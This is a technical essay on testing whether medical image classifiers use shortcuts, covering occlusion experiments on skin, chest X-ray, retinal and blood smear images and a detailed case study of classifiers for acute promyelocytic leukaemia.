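In an early study of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the diagnostic evidence from close-up photographs in stages and trained a new network at each stage (*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*). They first blacked out the lesion, which left its silhouette. Next they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the border but still showed the lesion's rough size. Finally they enlarged the rectangles to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 image.

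The networks still did much better than chance. *Crop it, but not too much*, by Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, gives the AUCs as 0.88 for whole images and 0.74 for the largest rectangles. When Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on completely blank images, its AUC was 0.5, so the scoring method did not cause the above-chance results. The pattern also persisted when they trained on one collection and tested on another.

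Bissoto and colleagues argue that the largest rectangles left no clinical information. That is nearly true, but they used an even bigger rectangle where a lesion needed one, so the size of the very largest lesions was still visible. Because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, this may explain part of the 0.74, though probably not most of it.

Nunnari and colleagues did the opposite, removing the outer 30% of each of 7,818 images of moles and melanomas and retraining the networks. The AUC barely changed (0.944 to 0.940). They conclude that the networks concentrate on the lesion when it is fully visible. But redundancy would explain the result equally well, because the retrained networks may have learned to classify images without the edges. The two studies are compatible, since a cue can allow better-than-chance classification on its own and still add nothing when the lesion is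 visible.

Healthy skin close to the lesion did seem to help. In images cropped tightly around the lesion, the networks correctly classified 94.7% of moles with the surrounding skin left in and 84.5% with it blacked out. A network may need normal skin to judge a lesion's colour, or inaccurate masks may have cut off parts of the lesion.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran the reverse test both with and without retraining. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from a collection called PadChest and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from one called Chákṣu. They prepared five versions of each image:

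- the full image;
- the image without the lungs (or, in the eye, the optic disc), removed along their exact outline;
- the image without a rectangular box around them;
- only the area inside the exact outline;
- only the area inside the box.

They trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, on each version and tested it on all five. The X-ray networks were trained to detect pneumonia, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall).

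In the 2024 preprint by Sourget and colleagues, networks trained on full X-rays detected effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. With everything inside the box visible, the AUC was 0.91. These networks also did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone for the other four conditions.

These results do not establish that the networks ignored the lungs. Effusion collects just outside the lungs, so a mask that follows their outline may leave the fluid visible, as Sourget and colleagues point out. The 0.47 may also partly reflect the networks' unfamiliarity with the images. Networks trained on lungs-only images reached at least 0.85 for effusion on such images, so the lung tissue or the mask's outline must have contained useful information.

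Removing the whole box is a stricter test because it also hides the area between and immediately around the lungs. Networks trained and tested on these images still reached at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia.

A better baseline for those figures than an AUC of 0.5 is a simple model that Sourget and colleagues trained without images. It received only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and it reached an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. An X-ray without lungs may still reveal all three facts, so they could account for a good part of the networks' success. The remaining gap of about 0.13 suggests that the networks also used other information.

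The networks used cues from more than one part of the image. When Sourget and colleagues gradually widened the lung masks, the largest drop in AUC for most conditions came only once the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image. Their SHAP maps showed that a network used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, a plausible shortcut because heart patients often have them. In X-rays with the lungs masked, the maps highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason.

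To check whether a person could do the same, they asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 X-rays, 15 from each version. The images without lungs or without the box contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing.

This supports the view that the networks used cues that doctors don't, but the evidence comes from one reader and a small sample. The resident also found many of the full images difficult, partly because he did not know the direction of the beam. A cue also doesn't have to be visible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks could predict patients' race from medical images even though experts could see no sign of it.

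### Eye photographs and the outline of the mask

The results for the eye photographs were more reassuring at first. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, with the size of the whole disc. A relatively large cup suggests glaucoma, but a large disc alone does not.

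Networks trained and tested on the full image scored 0.68, and those trained and tested on only the disc scored 0.78. The score was 0.58 for networks trained and tested without the disc, and 0.44 without the box around it. We would expect this pattern from networks that use the disc. However, 0.68 is already a weak score, so it had little room to fall.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks in only one class, either healthy eyes or eyes with glaucoma. For networks trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, meaning every eye with glaucoma scored higher than every healthy one. The enlargement added no information about the disease, so the networks had evidently learned to associate glaucoma with the size of the visible area or something closely related to it.

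The enlarged masks also exposed a thin ring of retina around the disc, and the networks may have responded to that ring instead of to size. Either way, the mask revealed the label. A heat map would not have shown the problem because it would have highlighted the disc, which is the right place to look.

The networks' internal representations would have been no more reliable. In the network trained on full images, removing the disc from an eye image left a representation with a similarity of 0.97 to the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Keeping only the disc gave 0.69. The disc-free images scored higher simply because they shared more pixels with the originals, so a reverse test should use the classifier's output.

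To reduce the risk from mask outlines, the tester can use a mask of the same size and shape in every image, large enough to cover the largest target. The tester can also train a classifier on the masks alone, drawn as black shapes on white. If that classifier reaches an AUC of 0.75, the outlines alone could explain an AUC of 0.75 on the masked photographs.

### Results on other collections

If networks trained without the relevant region learn shortcuts specific to their own collection, they should do badly on images from other collections, and networks trained on the region alone should do better. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 22,004 X-rays and 18,000 eye photographs from other collections. The mean AUCs were as follows.

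| Training images | Collapsed lung tissue | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Air around the lung | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box removed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Lungs or disc removed | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Full image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Only the box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Only lungs or disc | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

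As predicted, networks trained without the lungs or disc mostly performed close to chance. But those trained only on the lungs or disc often did just as poorly, and the full-image networks did best on four of the six conditions.

All the external images were complete, so a network trained on masked images was tested on an unfamiliar kind of picture as well as an unfamiliar collection. The table therefore doesn't show that restricting a network to the relevant region fails to help, and it is only weak evidence that the networks trained without lungs had learned shortcuts. Masking the external images in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

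### Disease signs outside the mask

The glaucoma result from Chákṣu contrasts with an earlier one. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) used 13,551 photographs from a clinic in Leuven, and their network had an AUC of 0.94 on whole images. They then covered the disc with black circles of increasing size and retrained the network. With the largest circle, which also hid a wide area around the disc, the AUC was about 0.88. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the network trained with the largest circle had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the one trained on whole images.

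Hemelings and colleagues suggest a medically plausible explanation. Glaucoma also thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads from the disc across the retina. Their heat maps were strongest where this layer is thickest, which is also where glaucoma most often damages it. If they are right, the network was detecting the disease in a place where doctors find it hard to see it.

Age is another possible explanation. In the Leuven images, the share with glaucoma rose from 3% among patients aged 20 to 39 to 82% among those aged 80 or over. Based on the published shares, ranking the images by 20-year age band alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. Networks can estimate age from photographs of the retina, so the 0.88 is less impressive than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The heat maps suggest that the network used the nerve fibres, but they don't rule out age.

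The two studies' results probably differ largely because of the training data. Hemelings and colleagues had about ten times as many images, and subtle signs are harder to learn from a small collection. A near-chance result in a reverse test may therefore mean only that the network was too poorly trained to find the cues outside the mask.

They also measured performance without retraining. A second network estimated the size of the cup relative to the disc. With a black circle just large enough to hide the disc, its estimates explained none of the variation between eyes. With a circle three times as wide, they explained 17%. The larger circle hid everything the smaller one did and more, so the smaller one must have interfered with the network's estimates in some way beyond hiding information.

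A cell's surroundings can also be informative for legitimate reasons. In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) trained networks to match fluorescent images of cells that had received the same treatment, either with their surroundings or with everything outside the cell set to zero. The benefit of including the surroundings varied greatly between collections but was similar across networks, which suggests that experimental design mattered most. The benefit was smallest in a collection from ten sites that had randomised sample positions.

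Treis and colleagues regard the background signal as largely specific to each batch of images. But in one collection, the surroundings raised a network's recall among the ten closest matches from 0.32 to 0.74 on a batch it had not seen. Part of the signal may therefore be biological, since the treatment also affects neighbouring cells, or may come from a layout the batches shared.

### The reverse test on blood smears

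A tester can hide all or part of a cell in a blood smear image. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, the interpretation depends on what remains visible.

| Hidden | Still visible | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cell, under a disc of fixed size | background and neighbouring cells | the slide or its source predicts the label |
| Cell, along its exact outline | background and silhouette | the same, or size and shape are enough |
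| Cytoplasm, filled with one flat colour | nucleus and cell outline | granules are not necessary |
| Everything outside the nucleus | nucleus alone | nuclear outline, size or chromatin is enough |

Hiding the whole cell is the closest equivalent of removing the lungs from a chest X-ray. If a classifier could still identify the five healthy cell types, that would be strong evidence of a shortcut, because all five occur on the same smears and the background should not indicate which one is in the middle. Success on leukaemia would be harder to interpret, because the disease often lowers the numbers of red cells and platelets, so the rest of the smear can contain real evidence.

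The fixed disc matters because a classifier could recognize small, round lymphocytes and large monocytes from an exact outline. The outline of a nucleus is also very informative. *K-CLUE* (2026), a method for sorting cells by whether they contain a protein associated with cell division, compares ways of filling the area around each cell. With a white fill, the main direction of variation in the internal representations of five of seven networks had an association of 0.60 to 0.72 with nuclear area. A classifier shown only the nucleus will therefore probably respond to its size as well as its chromatin.

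The right baseline is again not obvious. If five types are equally common, random guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.20, but a classifier that receives blank images gives the same answer every time and scores only 0.07. Running blank images and masks alone takes little compute and avoids mistaking a baseline score for success.

The tester also has to keep all cells from one slide, and preferably from one patient, in either the training set or the test set, because cells from the same slide share their stain, lighting and camera noise. *EMFE* (2026) cites a malaria study in which accuracy fell from 96.90% to 78.00% after the researchers split the images by patient.

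In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify which of 424 microscope fields a stained cervical cell came from. Given only patches of background without cells, the network identified the correct field 18.7% of the time, compared with 0.24% by chance. Every field in that collection contained cells of a single class, so a network that recognised the field could also predict the cell's class.

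However, networks that had trained on other cells from the test fields kept their advantage when the background was hidden. Ghosh and colleagues found that these networks were 1.73 percentage points more accurate than networks that had not, and 1.86 points more accurate when every background was masked in training and testing. Changing the colours of each test cell to match another field of the same class reduced the advantage from 1.72 to 0.46 points, so the cue was apparently at least partly in the colour of the cells themselves. A classifier that fails when shown only backgrounds may therefore still be using the slide's stain.

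Takeda, Sakai and Mitate (2024), in *Background removal for debiasing computer-aided cytological diagnosis*, studied stained cells from the mouth. Old slides turn yellow or brown, and the discolouration shows through the cells, so they argue that masking the background is not enough. They trained a network to separate each cell from the colour behind it. A classifier trained on the separated cells was 76% accurate, compared with 81% for one trained on the original images.

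Takeda and colleagues interpret the difference as a correction of an inflated score. That is plausible, but the separation also blurred the cells slightly, which could have reduced accuracy somewhat. Training and testing on the removed backgrounds would have been a useful check. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018), a study of fluorescent lymphocytes and neutrophils, describes a strict filter that removed the background so that the experimental set-up could not reveal the cell type. The researchers knowingly accepted that the filter would also delete some of the cell.

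Hiding only the cytoplasm is closer to an ordinary granule test. If the classifier still identifies the cell correctly, it can do so without seeing granules, but this doesn't show that it has taken a shortcut. In basophils, the tester would also need to hide the granules that lie over the nucleus.

No published study appears to have run a full reverse test on white blood cells, but one gives a good reason to do so. In *Tens of images can suffice to train neural networks*, Schouten, Matek and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to separate lymphoblasts, the immature cells of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, from other blood cells. The AUC was 0.97 with 200 training images, and most of the improvement came from the first 30. In a larger collection of acute myeloid leukaemia cells, 50 images were enough for an AUC of 0.91.

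They then made heat maps for networks trained on different numbers of images. With 10 or 50 images, the networks seemed to respond more to the surroundings of the cell. With 100 or 200, the emphasis moved to the cell, especially its nucleus, although the AUC was nearly the same as with the smaller training sets. A network trained on few images may thus get a high score partly by using the wrong part of the picture.

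The evidence is only suggestive, since Schouten and colleagues show maps for three cells and masked nothing. But a background shortcut is quite possible, because all the lymphoblasts came from patients and all the other cells from healthy people. The 250 images were also cut from 108 larger photographs, and without patient records they could not keep each person's cells together when splitting the data. Covering every cell with a disc of the same size and retesting the networks would show whether those trained on 50 images had learned to recognise leukaemia cells or the slides the cells came from.

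## Case study of a leukaemia classifier

Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) can kill within days. Its textbook sign is coarse granules, but in a sizeable minority of patients the granules are too small to see. A classifier that recognises APL by its granules would probably miss these patients. Researchers have published several APL classifiers, with heat maps and some occlusion maps, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them relies on granules.

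### Granules, Auer rods and the microgranular variant

APL accounts for 5 to 13% of acute myeloid leukaemia in adults. In most patients, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, which joins the genes *PML* and *RARA*. The resulting protein stops immature granulocytes from developing past the promyelocyte stage. Shestakova, Edgar and Rets (2025), in *Common Hematologic Emergencies*, report that long-term survival approaches 90% with modern drugs. But the leukaemic cells disturb blood clotting, and in a Swedish group of 105 patients, 29% died within 30 days. Doctors therefore start treatment before a genetic test confirms the diagnosis, often because someone noticed odd cells on a smear.

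A normal promyelocyte is large, with blue cytoplasm and dark purple granules. In the classic, hypergranular form of APL, the granules fill the cytoplasm and often hide part of the nucleus. Many cells also contain Auer rods, needle-like bodies that form when granules fuse and that sometimes lie in bundles. Auer rods show that a cell is cancerous, but they also occur in other myeloid leukaemias, so they don't establish APL on their own.

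In the microgranular variant, the granules are present but not visible under a light microscope. The nucleus usually has two lobes or a deep fold, and the cell can be mistaken for a monoblast, an immature cell that points to a different leukaemia. The amount of cytoplasm is not a reliable clue either. Shestakova and colleagues describe it as abundant, while *Molecular characteristics and chromatin texture features in acute promyelocytic leukemia* describes it as less abundant than in the classic form.

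The variant is not rare. *Molecular Heterogeneity of Pediatric AML with Atypical Promyelocytes Accumulation in Children* puts the hypergranular form at 60 to 70% of APL. Of the 173 patients in that study with a recorded form, 47 (27%) had few or no visible granules. Missing these cases would be serious, because the risk of a clotting disorder is especially high in this group, according to Amoth and Perry in *APL with PML::RARA*.

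Amoth and Perry add that most microgranular cases include some cells with prominent granules or Auer rods. Whether those cells are enough for a granule-reliant classifier to identify the case depends on how it combines its cell scores. Suppose 10 of a patient's 200 cells have visible granules and score 0.9 for APL, while the other 190 score 0.1. The patient's score is 0.14 if the classifier averages the cell scores and 0.9 if it takes the highest.

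### A classifier trained at one hospital

Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, trained networks to distinguish APL from other acute myeloid leukaemias, using blood smears from Johns Hopkins Hospital. Their discovery group had 82 patients from before 2019, 22 of them with APL. They tested the networks on 24 patients from 2019 onwards, 12 of them with APL. An automated microscope photographed up to 200 cells per patient, and each cell was labelled with its patient's diagnosis. A patient's score was the average of their cells' scores.

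The classifier's AUC fell from 0.890 in the discovery group to 0.743 in the later patients. Its AUC for single immature cells fell from 0.822 to 0.739. A second design, which learned from groups of cells instead of one cell at a time, did better on the later patients and matched or beat ten specialists who diagnosed the same patients from the cell images alone.

Chance or ordinary overfitting could explain much of the fall. With 12 patients per diagnosis, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.94 around a patient-level AUC of 0.743.

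But the ages of the slides also give a specific reason to suspect a shortcut. In the discovery group, every patient from before 2018 had APL, so all 60 patients with other leukaemias must have come from 2018. Sidhom and colleagues note that the stain changes colour slightly as a smear ages and varies between preparations. A network could have learned to associate the look of older slides with APL. In the later group, patients with both diagnoses came from the same period, so this cue would have helped little.

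Sidhom and colleagues knew about the problem and tried to counter it by adding a third class to the training data, made up of blurred copies of the cell images. Blurring keeps the slide's colours but removes the cell's fine structure. They hoped that training the networks to tell the copies from the real images would make them use that structure.

This method is ingenious but leaves a loophole. A network can use sharpness to recognise the blurred copies and then use colour to sort the sharp images. The rule "sharp and old-looking means APL" would fit all three classes, so training on the blurred copies would not penalise it.

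Manescu, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of acute promyelocytic leukemia in peripheral blood and bone marrow*, later trained a different kind of network on the same collection and reached an AUC of 0.96. They divided the patients at random instead of by date, so slides from before 2018 could appear in both the training and the test sets, where a date cue would help. But they also randomly varied the hue and brightness of the images during training, which should weaken any cue from the stain, and they started from a pretrained network. The higher AUC could reflect a better method, an easier test or both. Running their network on the original split by date would help to distinguish these explanations.

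### Nuclear pixels and platelets

To find out what their networks had learned, Sidhom and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the cells with the strongest predictions. The method attributed the predictions mostly to pixels in the nucleus for APL cells, and to pixels in the cytoplasm for cells from other leukaemias. The researchers suggest that chromatin is more condensed and central in APL than in the other leukaemias, and present this difference as a previously undescribed sign of APL.

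If they are right, this is encouraging for patients with microgranular disease, whose chromatin is visible even though their granules are not. But coarse granules often lie over the nucleus, so some of the importance assigned to "nuclear" pixels may be due to granules.

The choice of baseline causes a less obvious problem. Integrated gradients usually starts from a blank image, but Sidhom and colleagues started from a blurred copy of each cell. In the standard formula, the credit for pixel $i$ is

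$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar g_i$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline and $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient on the way from one image to the other. Blurring hardly changes an evenly coloured area. A cytoplasm pixel with a value of 0.60 might still be 0.60 after blurring, so it gets no credit, however much the network depends on its colour. A granule pixel that goes from 0.30 to 0.50 can get plenty.

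These maps therefore couldn't have revealed that a network was using the stain. They could even have made such a network seem sound. If it used the "sharp and old-looking" rule, the maps would highlight whatever showed that the image was sharp, which could be the nucleus because it is full of fine detail.

The study's most puzzling result is that even platelets carried information about the diagnosis when Sidhom and colleagues trained networks on every type of cell. Platelets are small cell fragments that help blood to clot, and they have neither a nucleus nor the granules of a promyelocyte. Sidhom and colleagues consider the finding consistent with the clotting disorder in APL.

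That is possible, but a low platelet count can't be the whole explanation. This network scored one image at a time, so individual platelets would have to look different in APL. A stain or batch cue shared by the whole slide would give the same result, because it would affect platelets, neutrophils and leukaemic cells alike. Sidhom and colleagues report the platelet signal in both the discovery group and the later patients, which is some evidence against slide age as the cause. But there were only 24 later patients, so a few unusual slides could have produced the signal in that group.

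### Why the network missed blue cells

Tsutsui and colleagues found the blue-cytoplasm problem in this dataset. After removing duplicated and corrupted images, they trained a ResNet-50 that reached an AUC of 0.77 on single cells, close to the original 0.739. It missed 78% of APL promyelocytes with blue cytoplasm, which were rare in the training set, and 57% of other APL promyelocytes. They judged the link between cytoplasm colour and APL spurious, partly because they found it only in the training set.

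The network also missed more than half of the APL promyelocytes without blue cytoplasm, so blue cytoplasm can't be the main cause of its errors on these cells. The gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups still needs an explanation, but the network may not have been responding to the colour itself.

Promyelocytes normally have blue cytoplasm. In classic APL, densely packed purple granules cover much of it, so a cell may look blue simply because it has few visible granules. *Approach to Acute Myeloid Leukemia with Increased Eosinophils and Basophils* describes an uncommon form of APL, first reported in 1982, in which the cytoplasm is deep blue and has few or no dark granules. This partly supports Tsutsui and colleagues by showing that blue cytoplasm is not evidence against APL, but it also suggests that the network may have missed the blue cells because they lacked the granules it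 relied on.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network learned the shortcut that blue means "not APL", adding more blue APL cells to the training set might remove it. If the network instead depends on granules, a fragile feature, extra blue APL cells would help only if they also had few granules.

The stain is a third possibility. Tsutsui and colleagues trained their colour predictor on cells with a different stain, so some of the "blue" cells may just come from slides with an unusual tint. The later group includes only 12 patients with APL, and two or three of them could have supplied most of the blue cells.

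### Can a network detect Auer rods?

Eckardt and colleagues took a more transparent approach in their 2022 study of APL. They had bone marrow images from 51 patients with APL, 1,048 with other acute myeloid leukaemias and 236 healthy donors. A single network that worked from whole images did poorly, so they trained separate detectors for myeloblasts (a less mature cell type), promyelocytes and Auer rods. A final network received only the proportion of cells each detector flagged.

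The promyelocyte detector had an AUC of 0.92. The Auer rod detector reached 0.84, with only 130 labelled cells that contained rods. The full system distinguished APL from other acute myeloid leukaemias with an AUC of 0.86, and from healthy marrow with an AUC of 0.96. The second comparison was easier, and differences between sources may also have raised its AUC, because the healthy donors all came from one centre and the patients came from many.

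An AUC of 0.84 is less useful for detecting Auer rods than it sounds. It corresponds roughly to finding 76% of the cells with rods and wrongly flagging 24% of the others. The typical image contained 169 cells, so at that setting the detector would flag about 40 cells in a patient who had no Auer rods. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real rods. Eckardt and colleagues also tried to build a detector for cells with bundles of rods, which are more characteristic of APL, but had too few examples.

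This design makes errors easier to trace. If a patient with microgranular APL gets a low APL score, a tester can check whether the promyelocyte detector missed the cells or the myeloblast detector classified them as myeloblasts. Basing the diagnosis on three proportions also leaves little room for the slide's colour to influence it directly, although each detector could still be sensitive to the stain.

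Eckardt and colleagues' occlusion maps of whole marrow images showed that their networks responded to cells, not to the background or smudges. This makes a background shortcut less likely, but the maps don't show whether the networks used granules, rods, chromatin or the colour of the cells.

The most direct evidence on Auer rods comes from Glüge, Balabanov and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of deep learning training strategies*. They trained networks to sort 171,374 marrow cells into 21 classes. One class, with 47 images, was for cells with bundles of Auer rods. Their best network correctly identified 42% of these cells, or about 20, and 66% of the cells it assigned to the class belonged there.

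Grad-CAM maps for correctly classified cells highlighted the rods, most clearly when the cytoplasm was wide and bright. In misclassified cells, the maps highlighted rod-like textures in the cytoplasm or nucleus. Glüge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in basophils. The maps highlighted the granules in correctly classified cells, but in some errors they highlighted the nucleus, where the classifier may have confused clumps of chromatin with granules.

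These maps suggest that a network can learn to use Auer rods, but the published examples include only four correct and four incorrect cells with rods. Glüge and colleagues also divided the data by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the network may have recognised a patient's stain. Occlusion would be a good test here because covering the rods with neighbouring cytoplasm should change the correct class to ordinary promyelocyte. If the network still assigns the cell to the rod class, it must be using something else, or the fill has left traces of the rods.

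*Deep Learning Identifies Abnormal Promyelocytes in Peripheral Blood Based on Morphological Analysis* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of APL in blood smears. It covers 422 patients from one hospital, 122 of them with APL. On cells from 150 patients not used in training, the network had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for four pathologists.

Grad-CAM highlighted granular cytoplasm and the contours of twisted nuclei. Wang and colleagues conclude that their model uses "biologically relevant features rather than spurious patterns". Grad-CAM can't support that conclusion, since it doesn't separate the granules from the tint of the cytoplasm. Staining artefacts caused some of the false alarms, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be overfitted to their hospital's staining.

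These maps seem to conflict with those of Sidhom and colleagues, which emphasised the nucleus in APL. However, the two studies differed in both their heat map methods and their tasks. The comparison group in the 2026 study consisted of healthy people and patients with conditions such as pneumonia, anaemia and myelodysplastic syndrome, with no other acute leukaemia listed. Granules may be enough to tell an abnormal promyelocyte from the cells in those smears, but they may not be enough to tell APL from another acute leukaemia.

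None of these APL studies appears to have reported results separately for microgranular patients. The overall AUC could therefore be high even if a classifier performs poorly on these patients, for whom reliance on granules would matter most.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A classifier like the one at Johns Hopkins might depend on granules and Auer rods, on chromatin, on the colour of the cytoplasm or on the stain of the whole slide. A tester could distinguish these possibilities in one experiment by altering the same cells in several ways without changing the trained classifier. The cells should come from patients who were not in the training data. Patients with both diagnoses should come from the same period, and those with APL should include both forms of the disease.

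The tester would make four edits to each APL promyelocyte:

- Replace the granules and Auer rods with clear cytoplasm.
- Flatten the chromatin to the mean colour of the nucleus. As a control, replace it with chromatin from another APL cell.
- Turn the cytoplasm blue but leave the granules and nucleus alone. As a control, shift the colour by the same amount towards a shade that is common in both diagnoses.
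- Match the colours of the whole image to a slide from a patient with another leukaemia. As a control, match them to a slide from another patient with APL.

The first edit removes dense purple granules, which also makes the cytoplasm bluer, so a classifier that uses only colour could appear to rely on granules. The tester should therefore run this edit twice, filling the removed areas once with natural blue cytoplasm and once with a tint that preserves the original average colour.

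The microgranular variant provides a control for this edit. A hypergranular cell has hardly any clear cytoplasm on which to place a control mask, but a microgranular cell has plenty, and its correct label is also APL. If filling the same pattern of spots in a microgranular cell lowers its APL score, the editing itself is causing the drop.

For a hypergranular cell, the explanations predict the following changes in the APL score, after subtracting the effect of the control.

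| Classifier relies on | Granules and rods hidden | Chromatin flattened | Cytoplasm turned blue | Whole image recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granules and rods | large fall with either fill | little change | little change | little change |
| Chromatin | little change | large fall | little change | little change |
| Cytoplasm colour | fall only with the bluer fill | little change | large fall | depends on the new shade |
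| Stain of the whole slide | little change | little change | perhaps a small fall | large fall |

If all four edits have little effect, the classifier may be able to use either granules or chromatin, so the tester should also remove both together.

Unaltered microgranular cells provide another check. A classifier that relies on granules should give them low scores, and painting in granules should raise those scores. One that relies on chromatin should do nearly as well on these cells as on hypergranular ones, provided their chromatin looks similar.

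The same approach can show why the classifier missed the blue cells. The tester would make two copies of each missed APL promyelocyte. In one, the tester would change the cytoplasm to the shade most common among APL cells in the training set. In the other, the tester would keep the blue and add granules. If changing the colour restores the APL score, colour was the problem. If only adding granules restores it, the cell had too few granules for the classifier.

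Platelets can help separate a stain cue from the clotting disorder. For a classifier trained on all cell types, the tester would match the colours of every slide to one standard and score the platelets again. The AUC for platelets should fall towards 0.5 if the stain was responsible, but stay about the same if the disease changes their size or shape. Covering each platelet with a disc of fixed size would then show whether the information was in the platelet or in the area around it.

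To test a patient's overall score, the tester must edit all of the patient's cells. If a classifier averages the scores of 200 cells, lowering one cell's score from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the patient's score by only 0.003.

The number of patients matters more than the number of cells, because all the cells on a slide share the same stain. If 27% of APL patients have the microgranular form, about three of the 12 later APL patients at Johns Hopkins would have it. Testing 30 patients with this form would require roughly 110 APL patients, more than three times as many as Sidhom and colleagues found in ten years at one large hospital.

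## What reliance on a small feature predicts for a new hospital

Relying on granules harms a classifier only at hospitals where the granules look different from those in the training images. The harm depends on how well the classifier does without granules, which an occlusion test can measure, and on how many of the new hospital's cells have lost their granules.

### A simple estimate

Suppose that a classifier's accuracy is $a$ on cells with the feature intact and $b$ on the same cells with the feature occluded. If a share $q$ of the cells at the new hospital lack the feature, the expected accuracy there is

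$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b = a - q\,(a-b)$$

The expected loss of accuracy at a new hospital is the drop in accuracy under occlusion multiplied by the share of cells there that lack the feature. For example, a hypothetical classifier correctly identifies 98% of granulocytes when their granules are visible and 55% when they are hidden. If 30% of the granulocytes at the new hospital have no visible granules, its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.85. If only 2% lack visible granules, expected accuracy is 0.97, so the classifier's strong reliance on them has little effect.

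The formula uses accuracies, so the occlusion effect in log-odds can't be entered directly. With two classes, an effect of 3.3 changes the label of a cell that scored 0.95 but not of one that scored 0.99. The tester has to count how many cells still get the right label after occlusion. If control masks cut the accuracy in the invented case from 0.98 to 0.93, up to five points of the fall under occlusion may come from the editing itself. Raising $b$ to 0.60 to allow for this gives an estimate of 0.87.

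Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy for one type of cell. To approximate normal adult blood, Sharma and Tapadiva use 62% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes, 5% monocytes, 2% eosinophils and 1% basophils. If only the basophils lost their granules, at the rates in the invented case, the classifier would identify 85% of basophils instead of 98%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the neutrophils lost theirs and every extra error turned a neutrophil into a monocyte, the reported share of monocytes would rise from 5% to 13%, which a doctor might mistake for a real excess. It is therefore better to calculate the estimate for each class and record which classes the misclassified cells are assigned to.

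$q$ is also uncertain. If a technician finds that 60 of 200 granulocytes have no visible granules, a standard 95% interval for $q$ is 0.24 to 0.36, which puts the accuracy between 0.82 and 0.88. The real uncertainty is larger, because cells on the same slide share a stain and cells from the same patient share a disease.

### Hypogranular neutrophils

Because of disease, the neutrophils with missing granules can be concentrated in a few patients. Myelodysplastic neoplasms (also called myelodysplastic syndromes) are the clearest example. In *AI-based detection of neutrophil dysplasia*, Romano, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) collected blood smears from 84 patients with these diseases. An expert judged the neutrophil changes to be prominent in 14 patients and individually labelled 4,443 neutrophils from those 14. The expert labelled 4,046 (91%) as dysplastic, meaning that the nucleus had too few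 lobes and the cytoplasm had few or no granules.

With $q$ at 0.91, the accuracy in the invented case drops to 0.59, so the classifier misidentifies about four in ten neutrophils from patients with the disease. If these patients supplied only 1% of a hospital's neutrophils, the hospital-wide accuracy would still be 0.976, which would look reassuring despite those errors.

Romano and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dysplastic neutrophils from normal ones, and its errors also clustered by patient. One healthy sample in the test set accounted for 82% of the misclassified cells from healthy samples, and two of the four patient samples accounted for 94% of those from patients. Results by patient are therefore more informative than a total over all cells.

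The formula assumes that an occluded cell is a fair substitute for a real cell without the feature, but a hypogranular neutrophil typically keeps some of its granules, up to a third. A classifier that needs only a few granules would therefore do better on such cells than $b$ suggests.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, which is often false in these diseases. Haematologica's atlas of blood and marrow cells shows some marrow neutrophils with pale, hypogranular cytoplasm and abnormally segmented nuclei, and others with clumped chromatin and fewer granules. An occlusion test on healthy cells hides the granules but leaves a healthy nucleus visible. A classifier that uses the nucleus instead will pass the test but may still fail on diseased cells.

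In another invented case, accuracy is 0.98 on untouched cells, 0.90 with the granules hidden, 0.92 with the nuclear lobes altered, and 0.40 with both changes. For $q = 0.3$, the granule test alone predicts an accuracy of 0.96. If the affected cells have both changes, the actual accuracy is 0.81.

The best check is to run the classifier on real hypogranular cells and use its accuracy on them in place of $b$. The labels should record granules and nucleus separately. Romano and colleagues combined missing granules and misshapen nuclei in one label, so their classifier's sensitivity of 0.95 doesn't show whether it responded to the granules, the nucleus or both.

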